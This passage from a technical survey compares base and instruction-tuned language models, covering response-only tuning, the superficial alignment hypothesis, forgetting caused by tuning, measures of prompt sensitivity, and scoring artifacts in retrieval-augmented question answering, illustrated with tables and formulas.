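Zhao and colleagues removed either the question or the answer from each URIAL example. With only the answers left in the prompt, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.83, almost the same as with complete examples (6.95). With only the questions, it scored 4.48, well below the 6.25 it got with no examples. This drop is to be expected, because a prompt full of unanswered questions looks like a quiz sheet.

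Tuning on responses alone can also teach a base model to answer requests. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a small set of requests paired with carefully chosen responses. Hewitt and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B on these responses, leaving the request field empty, and the resulting model won 43.3% of comparisons against a version tuned on the complete pairs. OLMo-7B, tuned the same way, won 43.7%. Its developers had not deliberately included instruction data in its pretraining, so hidden instruction data is unlikely to explain the result.

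They also found out why it works. They took pairs of requests and checked whether a model gave the right response a higher probability than the response to the other request. The base version of Llama-2-7B did so in 80.4% of cases and the tuned version in 77.4%. The base model could already match responses to requests, but it gave both responses a tiny probability compared with other continuations, such as another question. Training on responses raises the probability of all of them together, so the right one becomes the most likely output.

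Even training on one narrow task can help a base model answer general requests. Llama-2-7B won 23.7% of comparisons after training on school maths problems alone, 22.9% after poems and 14.6% after recipes. The poetry model did not answer other requests in verse. After training on chess games, the model won only 2.1%, because it responded to almost everything with chess moves. A developer who tunes a base model for one narrow task may therefore end up with a general chatbot, and Hewitt and colleagues recommend testing it as one.

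An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, ran a similar experiment, called Response Tuning, on four base models and three sets of responses. People judged 90% of the responses from Gemma-2-9B acceptable, and 84% of those from Gemma-2-2B. The models also learned to refuse unsafe requests after training on the refusals without the requests.

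The models trained only on responses were less precise. On a test that splits each request into separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 69% of them after training on responses alone and 77% after training on instruction-response pairs. One request asked for exam questions, each followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model put the keywords before the questions and used commas. A parser might reject every line, even though a human reader would hardly mind. The pairs therefore still matter for a question-answering system, because they connect a stated condition with a response that obeys it.

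### A thousand examples

LIMA is full instruction tuning on a very small scale. Zhou and colleagues tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, without preference tuning. They took 750 pairs from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing collection. They added a new token to mark the end of each turn, and the model learned from those pairs alone to end its answers with it.

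In 300 comparisons, people rated LIMA's response as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. Against OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had undergone preference tuning, the figure was 65%. GPT-4 and DaVinci003 were the leading models of April 2023. The researchers also checked 50 of LIMA's responses by hand and found that 44 met the request. In tests with a smaller model, more varied requests and better responses improved the results, but adding more examples alone did not.

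Zhou and colleagues explained this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people.

### The case that tuning adds only style

The best argument for the hypothesis is how little information it takes to change a base model. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned this into a measurement. For a model with weights $\theta$, a task $T$ and a target score $\delta$, they define the complexity of the task as the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target with the model's help:

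$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P, \theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

The program contains whatever a developer adds to the base model, such as a compressed prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but any program that works gives an upper limit. The base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on the school maths test GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. A program this small can supply a format and some examples, but hardly the ability to do arithmetic.

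*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that an even smaller change, setting the first few tokens of the response, raised the score of the base Olmo-3-7B model from 42% to 78% on the competition problems in MATH-500. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%.

Reinforcement learning may mostly make good answers more frequent. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before such training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further and concludes that no later training can bring out an ability the model never acquired in pretraining.

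This position explains why a base model can become something like an assistant through three rules that ignore the question, or through training on a list of responses or a collection of poems. None of these methods should work if tuning had to teach the model how to answer.

### The case that it adds more

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned two copies of the base version of Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples each, one from LIMA's data and the other from GSM8K's training problems. The LIMA model answered 14.7% of the GSM8K test questions correctly and the maths model 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged which model's responses were better, it chose the LIMA model 84.4% of the time and the maths model 0.24%. Preference ratings like those in the LIMA study can evidently miss wrong answers.

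They also sorted the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors had mostly gone after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set of 7,500. Accuracy followed a power law, rising steadily with the number of examples. The hypothesis doesn't obviously explain this rise, since a model shouldn't need thousands of examples to learn a format.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis doesn't depend on reaching the highest possible score. They argue that a short program gets a model to a good score, while the last few points may need much more information. But their own results include a gain that is hard to describe as a change in style. The best score they could get from the base version of SmolLM3 on GSM8K was 58.4%, even with programs of several gigabytes, while the tuned version reached 82.8%. Its developers had included GSM8K's training problems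 in the tuning data, which accounts for some of the difference but doesn't make it superficial.

The dispute is partly about what counts as having an ability. The base model in the reinforcement learning study solved those 29 problems in 23.5% of single attempts, so a researcher can fairly say that it could already solve them. But a question-answering system that runs the model once would return a wrong answer about three times out of four, and it cannot identify which of 64 attempts is right. Some of the successes may have been luck, because a flawed solution can end in the right number.

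More recent work mostly suggests that brief tuning teaches a model the format of its output, while further training can improve its reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found that a little tuning on form alone taught a small OLMo model the structure of its output, and that reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* likewise concludes that short training mainly teaches a format, while longer training can add modest gains in reasoning. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, it is still an open question whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve, but there is evidence that learning from a stronger model's solutions does. Tuning of this kind may therefore add abilities that pretraining didn't supply.

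The hypothesis holds up well for the failures that make a base model unusable in a question-answering system, because answering, stopping and keeping to a simple layout take very little training. It is a poor guide to accuracy on hard questions and to meeting strict conditions, where adding more examples that pair requests with responses continues to improve results.

### What tuning can damage

*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) found that whether tuning affects a model's knowledge as well as its style depends on the method. The study compared full tuning, which can change every weight, with LoRA, which keeps the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. LoRA mostly changed how sentences began. Full tuning changed word probabilities throughout the response, and the models made more factual errors, often using details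 from similar examples in the tuning data. LoRA with 1,000 examples produced more factual responses than full tuning with 326,000. However, Meta's chat version of Llama-2-7B beat all the models tuned in the study, so poor public tuning data may partly explain these results.

Tuning can also lower benchmark scores, even with LoRA. When An and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 52,000 pairs, its score fell from 63.4% to 59.8% on MMLU's exam questions and from 55.7% to 51.0% on GSM8K. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports both forgetting and improvement on knowledge questions for the tuned versions of Qwen2.5. A model's average score can therefore stay the same even though it now misses questions it used to get right.

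A model can score lower on a benchmark without losing knowledge. Lin and colleagues cite a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters whose score on the reasoning test BBH fell from 36.9 to 2.8 after one kind of tuning. Baidu's model lost nearly half its BBH score just because it kept writing after correct answers, so the LLaMA model's drop could well be due to format too.

Developers can tell missing knowledge from missing behaviour by testing the model with both generated answers and likelihood scoring. *InstructReplay* (2026) used both tests on small instruction-tuned models after training them further on new facts. The models' scores collapsed on tests that required written answers, and their responses became much shorter, but their MMLU scores, which came from comparing probabilities, barely changed. The models still had most of their knowledge but had lost the behaviour they gained from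 instruction tuning.

Fine-tuning can also make a model forget facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes a test in which a model is trained on a mixture of new facts and facts it could already recall, then questioned about other facts that it could recall before but that were not in the training data. If it now gets those wrong, the cause is forgetting.

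How much instruction following a model loses depends on the type of training. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning caused almost no loss in the models it examined. For tuning on new facts, *InstructReplay* recommends first having the original model answer about 10,000 general requests, then mixing those answers into the training data. This prevented most of the loss and hardly slowed the learning of the new facts.

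## How this failure differs from prompt sensitivity in tuned models

Instruction tuning makes a model respond to requests, but the model's results can still change when a developer rewords a request without changing its meaning. This prompt sensitivity is easy to mistake for the failure of base models, because both can produce a low score that a different prompt improves. A tuned model with uneven results may only need better wording, but rewording a plain request rarely makes a base model start answering.

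### Two problems behind one score

For a given wording $w$, the earlier formula for yield condenses to two rates:

$$s(w) = u(w)\; a(w)$$

For a prompt with wording $w$, let $u(w)$ be the share of outputs that are usable and $a(w)$ the share of usable outputs that are correct. A base model with no examples in its prompt typically fails because $u(w)$ is low for nearly every ordinary wording. A tuned model typically has a fairly high $u(w)$, and prompt sensitivity means that $u(w)$, $a(w)$ or both change with the wording.

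If a test doesn't require the model to write a response, much of the difference between base and tuned models can disappear. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open models from five families, most of them in both base and tuned versions. The models read short stories in which someone moves an object, sometimes while its owner is away. Each story ended with an unfinished sentence about where the owner looks for the object or thinks it is, and software compared the probabilities the model gave to the two possible places. Larger models were more accurate, but instruction tuning had no significant effect. The base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 13B tied for the highest accuracy, at 74.5%. The study covered only one kind of reasoning task, which a base model could do by completing a sentence.

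### Five wordings of one question

Suppose a developer has 100 passages about bridges and asks a base model and a tuned model for each bridge's opening year, using five wordings of the question. The table gives invented percentages of usable answers.

| Wording | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| When did the bridge open? | 4 | 82 |
| In what year did the bridge open? | 6 | 74 |
| Give the year the bridge opened. | 3 | 88 |
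| The bridge opened in which year? | 8 | 61 |
| What is the bridge's opening year? | 5 | 79 |
| Mean | 5.2 | 76.8 |

The simplest measure of prompt sensitivity is the range, also called the spread, which is the best result minus the worst. Another is the standard deviation, which uses all $k$ wordings:

$$\text{range} = \max_j s_j - \min_j s_j, \qquad \text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} (s_j - \bar{s})^2}$$

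In these formulas, $s_j$ is the result for wording $j$ and $\bar{s}$ is the mean. The base model's range is 5 points, less than a fifth of the tuned model's 27, because the base model fails on about 95 questions in 100 whatever the wording. A low range can therefore reflect consistent failure, and even a program that never outputs anything would have a range of zero.

The base model's range could be due to chance alone. Suppose the developer had tested each wording on a different set of 100 questions, and wording made no difference. A model with a true rate of 5.2% would still show an average range of about 5 points. A model with a true rate of 76.8% would show about 10 points, well below the tuned model's 27.

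Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, deals with this problem by measuring how much the result for each question varies. If $s_{ij}$ is 1 when wording $j$ succeeds on question $i$ and 0 when it fails, the variance for that question is

$$v_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} (s_{ij} - \bar{s}_i)^2$$

A question that the model fails under every wording has a variance of zero, which lowers the average and makes the model look less sensitive to wording than it is. Sadrieh therefore also computes a conditional variance, averaged only over questions where the model succeeds under at least one wording.

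Suppose the base model never gives a usable answer to 90 of the 100 questions and gives a usable answer to the other 10 under two or three of the five wordings. Suppose also that the tuned model gives a usable answer to 60 questions under all five wordings and to the other 40 under two or three. These assumptions fit the percentages in the table. Each question with mixed results has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24.

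Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, use a related measure that splits the total variance into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

$Y$ is the result, 1 or 0, for a given question and wording. $V_{\text{item}}$ is the variance that comes from some questions being harder than others, and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the average of the variances $v_i$. The brittleness score is $V_{\text{prompt}}$ as a share of the total variance. The next table shows all these measures for the invented results.

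| Measure | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 5 points | 27 points |
| Standard deviation | 1.7 points | 9.1 points |
| Variance per question, all questions | 0.024 | 0.096 |
| Share of variance due to wording | 49% | 54% |
| Variance per question, without those that always fail | 0.24 | 0.096 |

The tuned model is four times as sensitive as the base model by the third measure, and the two are about equally sensitive by the fourth. By the last, the base model is two and a half times as sensitive as the tuned model. A measure of sensitivity is therefore of little use without the mean. The mean also indicates how much a developer could gain from trying several wordings. If the system ran all five wordings on every question and kept any usable answer, the base model's rate would rise only to 10%, while the tuned model's would reach 100%.

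A high and stable score can also mislead. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another. Without examples in the prompt, every model without instruction tuning, including the largest GPT-3, scored only slightly above chance. T0, an early tuned model, did much better, but its 3-billion-parameter version did about equally well when the prompt asked a different question, such as whether the text was sports news. A question-answering system needs a model whose answers change when the meaning of the question changes, but not when only the wording does.

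### Early measurements

The two best-known studies of prompt sensitivity used models that are now obsolete. In one of them, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the prompt's format: capital letters in labels, separators such as colons, spacing, and the numbering of options. They sampled 10 formats for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five worked examples in the prompt. Across models and numbers of examples, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B.

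The effect persisted with larger models and more examples, and it appeared in both the base and tuned versions of Falcon-7B. Most of these results came from likelihood scoring, so the models didn't have to produce a readable answer. When Sclar and colleagues checked whether the generated text began with the right answer, the ranges were even larger. A change of format can therefore alter which option a model scores as most likely, as well as whether it gives a readable answer.

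*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested models with paraphrased instructions. GPT-3.5 wrote the paraphrases and people removed the faulty ones, leaving an average of 240 per task in one benchmark and 175 in another. The main evaluation tested 16 instruction-tuned models on 100 questions per paraphrase. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another.

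With only 100 questions per paraphrase, chance accounts for some of this reshuffling, but not all of it, because the differences between paraphrases were statistically significant in 21 of 25 tasks. Mizrahi and colleagues also measured how similarly the models ranked across paraphrases, using Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on LMentry, a set of simple language tasks, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BBH. The BBH prompts all included an example of the required answer format, which may have made the rankings more stable, though the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and in the number of models tested.

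### Whether tuning reduces prompt sensitivity

Studies that compare base and tuned versions of the same model disagree about the effect of tuning. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, introduced a sensitivity index that doesn't depend on correct answers. For $N$ prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with the same intent, and the response $y_j$ that the model generates for each prompt $x_j$, the index is

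$$\psi = \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\; \frac{\left| \ln P(y_j \mid x_i) - \ln P(y_j \mid x_j) \right|}{L_j}$$

where $L_j$ is the number of tokens in $y_j$ and the mean covers every ordered pair of different prompts. In words, the software takes the response to one prompt and computes how much its probability changes when another prompt replaces the original. An index of 0 means no change at all, and an index of 0.25 means a typical change by a factor of about 1.3 per token. Unlike accuracy, the index separates a model that always gives the same wrong answer from one that gives a new wrong answer each time.

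For each prompt, the researchers made 20 versions with different templates, 20 paraphrases and 20 versions with spelling mistakes. The table gives the index for two of the combinations they tested. The Alpaca prompts are open-ended requests.

| Model | Templates on MMLU, base | Templates on MMLU, tuned | Paraphrases on Alpaca, base | Paraphrases on Alpaca, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.12 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
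| Llama 3 8B | 1.11 | 1.05 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.22 | 1.46 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 7B | 1.67 | 1.50 | 0.28 | 0.63 |

The tuned versions were less sensitive to multiple-choice templates in three of the four pairs, but more sensitive to paraphrases of open-ended requests in all four. The base models' low index values on Alpaca don't show that they answered reliably, because a base model that continues every paraphrase with the same new question also has an index close to zero.

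The tuning data also matters. Llama 2 7B's sensitivity index for MMLU templates fell from 1.12 to 0.23 after training on FLAN, a collection of tasks with many multiple-choice questions in varied templates. Meta's chat version scored 0.81. In their later study of 525 tuned models, Chatterjee and colleagues applied the index to paraphrased and misspelled Alpaca prompts, among other variants. The usual loss, which counts only response tokens, gave the lowest sensitivity in one of 15 combinations of model and dataset. Llama 3 8B became more sensitive than its base version with all three datasets. Giving response tokens less weight in the loss consistently reduced sensitivity.

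Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, reached a more favourable conclusion about tuning. They studied 50 open models using five templates that differed in details such as capital letters and separators. Their method masks words in the question and its options to work out how much each combination of words raises or lowers the correct answer's score, then compares these contributions under two templates. The resulting index runs from 0 for identical contributions to 2 for entirely opposite ones.

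Almost all the tuned models had a lower index than their base versions, and further tests with paraphrases and open-ended requests gave the same result. The 50 models scored from 1.27 to 1.75 on the index, so even the steadiest was far from 0. When the answer stayed the same under both templates, 60% to 80% of the important contributions still changed substantially.

The two indices measure different things, which may explain some of the disagreement. Qin and colleagues' index uses only the score of the correct answer and divides each change by the size of the contributions, so a model can't get a low index just by giving that answer a tiny probability. POSIX covers everything the model writes, including text that doesn't answer the question. Neither index directly measures how often a system would return a usable answer.

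Both studies found that worked examples reduce prompt sensitivity. One example in the prompt cut the base Mistral 7B's index for MMLU templates from 1.22 to 0.20, but the tuned version's index fell only from 1.46 to 1.39. Qin and colleagues found that for most models the first example reduced sensitivity more than later ones did. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites similar evidence from a third measure, PromptSensiScore. Examples also help a base model to answer at all, so an improvement after adding one doesn't show which problem the model had.

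A model that responds weakly to instructions may also be insensitive to their wording. *Promptception* (2025), a study of models that process images as well as text, found open models less responsive to prompt changes than proprietary ones, which it attributes to the proprietary models' more extensive instruction tuning. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review, concludes that tuning changes the form of prompt sensitivity without removing it. Tuned models depend less on carefully written examples but can still react to phrasing, conversation structure and the requested output format.

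Developers can also train a model to be less sensitive to wording. Sadrieh tuned four models on several wordings of each request and found that for 57% of the trainable weights, at least one wording pushed the weight up while another pushed it down. Standard training averages these changes, so they partly cancel out. Sadrieh's methods average only the changes that agree with the dominant direction for each weight. In models where training could change every weight, this nearly halved the variance per question with little loss of accuracy. Training on more wordings alone raised accuracy but didn't reliably reduce the variance.

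### How much comes from the scoring

Rewording a prompt can change the form of a model's answer but not its meaning, so a rigid scoring rule marks a correct answer wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this explains much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier studies. They tested seven tuned models, including Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4o-mini, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the open models' multiple-choice answers first by likelihood, then by having Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether the generated answer meant the same as the reference answer.

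On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the templates was 28 percentage points under likelihood scoring and only 0.5 points with the judge. With the judge, the average correlation between the templates' rankings of the four open models also rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. A good rule can work as well as a judge, as on the maths benchmark MATH, where the judge and software that recognizes equivalent expressions both gave a correlation of 0.96.

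Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. The researchers take this as further evidence that templates have little effect, but it also means that about one question in four had right answers under some templates and wrong answers under others. On ARC-Challenge, this was true of 14% of the sampled questions for Gemma-2, even though its overall accuracy was almost constant, so gains on some questions evidently cancelled losses on others.

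Sadrieh found the same pattern by comparing the range of a model's average score across wordings with the average range for individual questions. About 54% of the variation in individual questions came from different wordings suiting different questions, so choosing the wording with the best average would not remove it. Stable average accuracy is enough for a leaderboard, but the answer to a single user's question may still depend on the phrasing.

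*Brittlebench* shows that some changes to a prompt still lower average scores in more recent models. Romanou and colleagues prompted GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models to output the letter of the right option. The table gives the average drop in accuracy across six multiple-choice benchmarks, in percentage points, under the most harmful change of each kind.

| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrases |
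|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5. This broadly agrees with the results of Hua and colleagues in *Flaw or Artifact?*. Typos and stray characters, which that paper did not test, caused larger losses. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made some questions clearer, so a hurried customer's phrasing could do more damage. In a separate test with typos, missing words and extra spaces, reasoning before answering reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

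These figures exaggerate the effect of a typical change because each is the worst result in its group. Wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones, but each test ran only once, so any randomness in the outputs counts as an effect of wording. A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, though a ranking changes even if only two models with nearly equal scores swap places.

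The dispute matters less to a developer than to a researcher. If a tuned model answers "the second option" where the parser expects "B", a researcher can fairly blame the scoring, since the model had the right answer. But the travel site's database still receives nothing. The developer can fix this by changing the parser or the requested format, without changing the model. If a base model writes another question instead of an answer, better scoring won't help, because the output contains no answer.

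### Where the two problems overlap

Base models are also prompt-sensitive, sometimes extremely. One unsuitable template reduced Qwen2.5-Math-7B's maths scores to zero. Adding "Q:" and "A:" to a question doesn't change its meaning, but it can determine whether a base model answers. The failure to answer described in the earlier sections is therefore also prompt sensitivity by the usual definition.

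A tuned model can behave like a base model if its prompt lacks the chat template. It learned to respond after particular markers, and without them it may treat a question as ordinary text to continue. Some retrieval tests ran a tuned Llama 3 model without its template.

In typical cases, the two failures differ in how the model handles plain requests in the prompt format meant for it. A tuned model answers most of them, with some variation. A base model with little instruction data in its pretraining has no such format. Base models such as Qwen2.5-Math fall in between.

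### Finding the cause of a poor result

A developer can usually find the cause by running the same 50 to 100 questions through a short series of tests. The decoding settings should stay fixed, and the software should save every output before extracting the answer. Recording the share of usable answers separately from the share of correct ones also helps.

1. Check the exact name of the checkpoint. Naming differs between families: Llama-3.1-8B is a base model and its tuned version has "Instruct" in the name, while Qwen3-8B is tuned and its base version has "Base" in the name. If the system has loaded a base model by mistake, switching to the tuned version may solve the whole problem.

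2. Apply the right template. For a tuned model, print the full text that reaches the model and compare it with the developer's documentation, because software can leave the template out or add it twice. If the usable rate jumps after a correction, the template was the cause. For a base model, start with plain text and labels such as "Question:" and "Answer:".

3. Add two or three worked examples. If a base model goes from almost no usable answers to many, it could do the task but the earlier prompt didn't make an answer likely. If the answers become readable but are mostly wrong, the model may lack the knowledge or the reasoning ability. A drop suggests that the examples are faulty or that they don't suit this model, as with Qwen2.5-Math.

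4. Write at least five paraphrases and run all of them on the same questions. A low usable rate for every paraphrase means that the model still isn't responding properly, however small the range. A high mean with a wide range points to prompt sensitivity. If the decoding rule involves chance, run one paraphrase several times as well, because those runs show how much the results vary without any change in wording. If users type their own questions, include some with typos.

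5. Read about 20 raw outputs from the best paraphrase and 20 from the worst. New questions and invented passages mean that the model is continuing the text. Correct answers in an unexpected form call for a different parser or a clearer format instruction. If the outputs are readable but the answers themselves change, the model is sensitive to the wording, and the developer can choose the best paraphrase, take a vote across several or try another checkpoint. The chosen wording then needs a test on new questions, since the best of five results on one set is partly luck.

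## Why base models sometimes score higher than tuned ones

A base model can score higher than its tuned version on the same questions. Some published studies report leads of 10 to 30 points. Much of that lead probably comes from how the researchers prompted the models and scored the outputs, but at least one recent comparison found a base model that does recall more facts than its tuned version.

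### A 2024 test with retrieved documents

*A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) compared base and tuned models in retrieval-augmented generation. The study used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B, all now old, and compressed their weights to 4 bits each to save computing resources. The questions came from Natural Questions (NQ) and TriviaQA. For each question, a search program retrieved one to ten 100-word passages from Wikipedia.

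The prompt was to extract the answer from one of the passages, or to reply "NO-RES" if none contained it. Generation stopped after 15 tokens on NQ and 50 on TriviaQA. Under containment scoring, an output counted as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it. The tuned models ran both with and without their chat templates, except Falcon, which has no fixed template. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with five passages.

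| Model | NQ, base | NQ, tuned | NQ, tuned with template | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, tuned | TriviaQA, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 30.22 | 19.21 | 0.45 | 61.24 | 46.14 | 18.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.08 | 22.57 | 18.10 | 58.97 | 15.73 | 34.18 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.66 | 31.67 | 27.45 | 62.02 | 56.97 | 54.37 |
| Falcon 7B | 21.95 | 20.08 | – | 45.60 | 38.42 | – |

The base models scored higher than the tuned ones in every comparison except Mistral on NQ, and Cuconasu and colleagues put their average lead at 20%. Some of the tuned scores come from models that weren't working properly. Without its template, the tuned Llama 3 generated random text when the prompt had only a few passages. It scored 2.62% on TriviaQA with two passages and 58.61% with ten.

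### How a 15-token cap favours the base model

Containment scoring ignores any text a base model writes after its answer, and the length cap keeps that text short. The rates for ending and readability in the yield formula are therefore close to one. Tuned models typically err by starting with a wordy opening, so a short cap can cut off their output before the answer appears. The next table applies different scoring rules to invented answers to the bridge question.

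| Output | Containment, 15 tokens | Containment, 200 tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1932", followed by a new question about the bridge | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| "Based on the provided documents, the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened to the public in March 1932." | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| "1932" | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Cuconasu and colleagues blame wordiness for the low scores with the template. Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2024) measured how much wordiness can matter in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*. They gave the chat version of Llama 2 7B questions from NQ with eight retrieved passages. Its exact-match score was 0.64%, but on average its responses contained 59.28% of the words in the reference answer. This second measure gives partial credit, and they used a different search program, so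 59.28 isn't directly comparable with the 0.45 in the earlier table, but a model that lacked the answers would be very unlikely to score that high.

Human evaluators checked 1,200 responses from four early tuned models, all to questions where the search had found the right passage. They judged 961 of the responses correct, but exact match accepted only 22% of those. Of the correct responses, 448 shared few words with the reference answer, most often (61%) because the response was more elaborate.

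In a second version of their test, Cuconasu and colleagues asked for a supporting quotation after the answer, added a worked example to the prompt and raised the cap to 200 tokens. With five passages from NQ, the chat version of Llama 2 without its template rose from 19.21% to 32.16%, while the base version rose from 30.22% to 34.09%. The gap shrank from 11 points to 2, but it isn't clear how much the higher cap contributed because all three changes were made at once. With its template, the chat version still scored only 8.45%, so the cap can't be the only cause of that low score.

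A mistake in the template can also make a tuned model wordy. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) reports that a tuned Llama 3.1 model received prompts in the style of Llama 2's template. Its answers ran to the 64-token limit, with a median of 45 words. After the researchers corrected the template, median answer lengths in their tests ranged from two to seven words.

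### Credit for answers that the prompt ruled out

Containment scoring also counts "NO-RES" as wrong, even when the prompt requires it because the passage lacks the answer. On TriviaQA with one passage per question, the passage contained the answer 39.15% of the time, so a model that always followed the prompt could score at most 39.15%. The base Llama 2 scored 55.85%, which means it must have answered at least 16.7% of the questions correctly from memory when the prompt required "NO-RES".

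Cuconasu and colleagues separately measured how often models abstained by answering "NO-RES" when they should have. The base Llama 2 seldom did. The chat version without its template did so 30.23% of the time with one passage, and less often with more passages. The tuned Llama 3 averaged about 35%, and the tuned Falcon almost never abstained.

Even a weak tendency to abstain can reverse a ranking. Suppose the retrieved passages contain the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and the tuned model abstains on 30% of the other 40.

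| Outcome (invented numbers) | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the passages: correct | 45 | 42 |
| Answer in the passages: wrong | 15 | 14 |
| Answer in the passages: "NO-RES" | 0 | 4 |
| No answer in the passages: correct from memory | 16 | 8 |
| No answer in the passages: wrong | 23 | 20 |
| No answer in the passages: "NO-RES" | 1 | 12 |
| **Containment score** | **61** | **50** |
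| **Correct under the rule in the prompt** | **46** | **54** |

The base model answers more questions correctly in this example, but the tuned model is more useful in a system that must answer only from its sources. Cuconasu and colleagues likewise describe a trade-off between accuracy and trustworthiness.

Researchers tested whether the "NO-RES" rule explained the base models' lead by removing it from the prompt. On NQ, base Llama 2's average lead over its chat version, run without the template, fell from 9.2 points to 4.2. The base models still led in most comparisons, including all those on TriviaQA, but on NQ the tuned Llama 3 without its template was slightly ahead with five or more passages, and the tuned Mistral was ahead with three or more.

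Memory accounts for much of the remaining difference. With no passages, the base Llama 2 scored 55.57% on TriviaQA, only 6 points less than with five passages. Its chat version scored 41.73% with its template and 37.33% without. These scores reflect what each model can recall in a few words, and are weak evidence of how well it would read a company's own documents, which it has never seen.

Tuned models can also abstain too much. Adlakha and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" if the passages didn't contain the answer. On NQ, the chat version of Llama 2 declined 97.8% of the time when it received an irrelevant passage, but also 57.8% of the time when it received the right one. Alpaca, another early tuned model, never declined in either case. A developer therefore has to test abstention both with passages that contain the answer and with passages that don't, whichever checkpoint the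 system uses.

### Chain-of-thought decoding

A 2026 study of maths questions found a larger lead for base models, using a special decoding method that it applied only to them. Wang and Zhou (2024) developed this method, chain-of-thought decoding, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* to get a base model to write out the working that leads to an answer before giving it.

A base model often begins with a bare answer, because written questions are often followed by one. Once it has written a wrong number, it rarely recovers. The working may still be among its less likely continuations, and the method searches for it:

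1. The software puts the question after "Q:" and ends the prompt with "A:".
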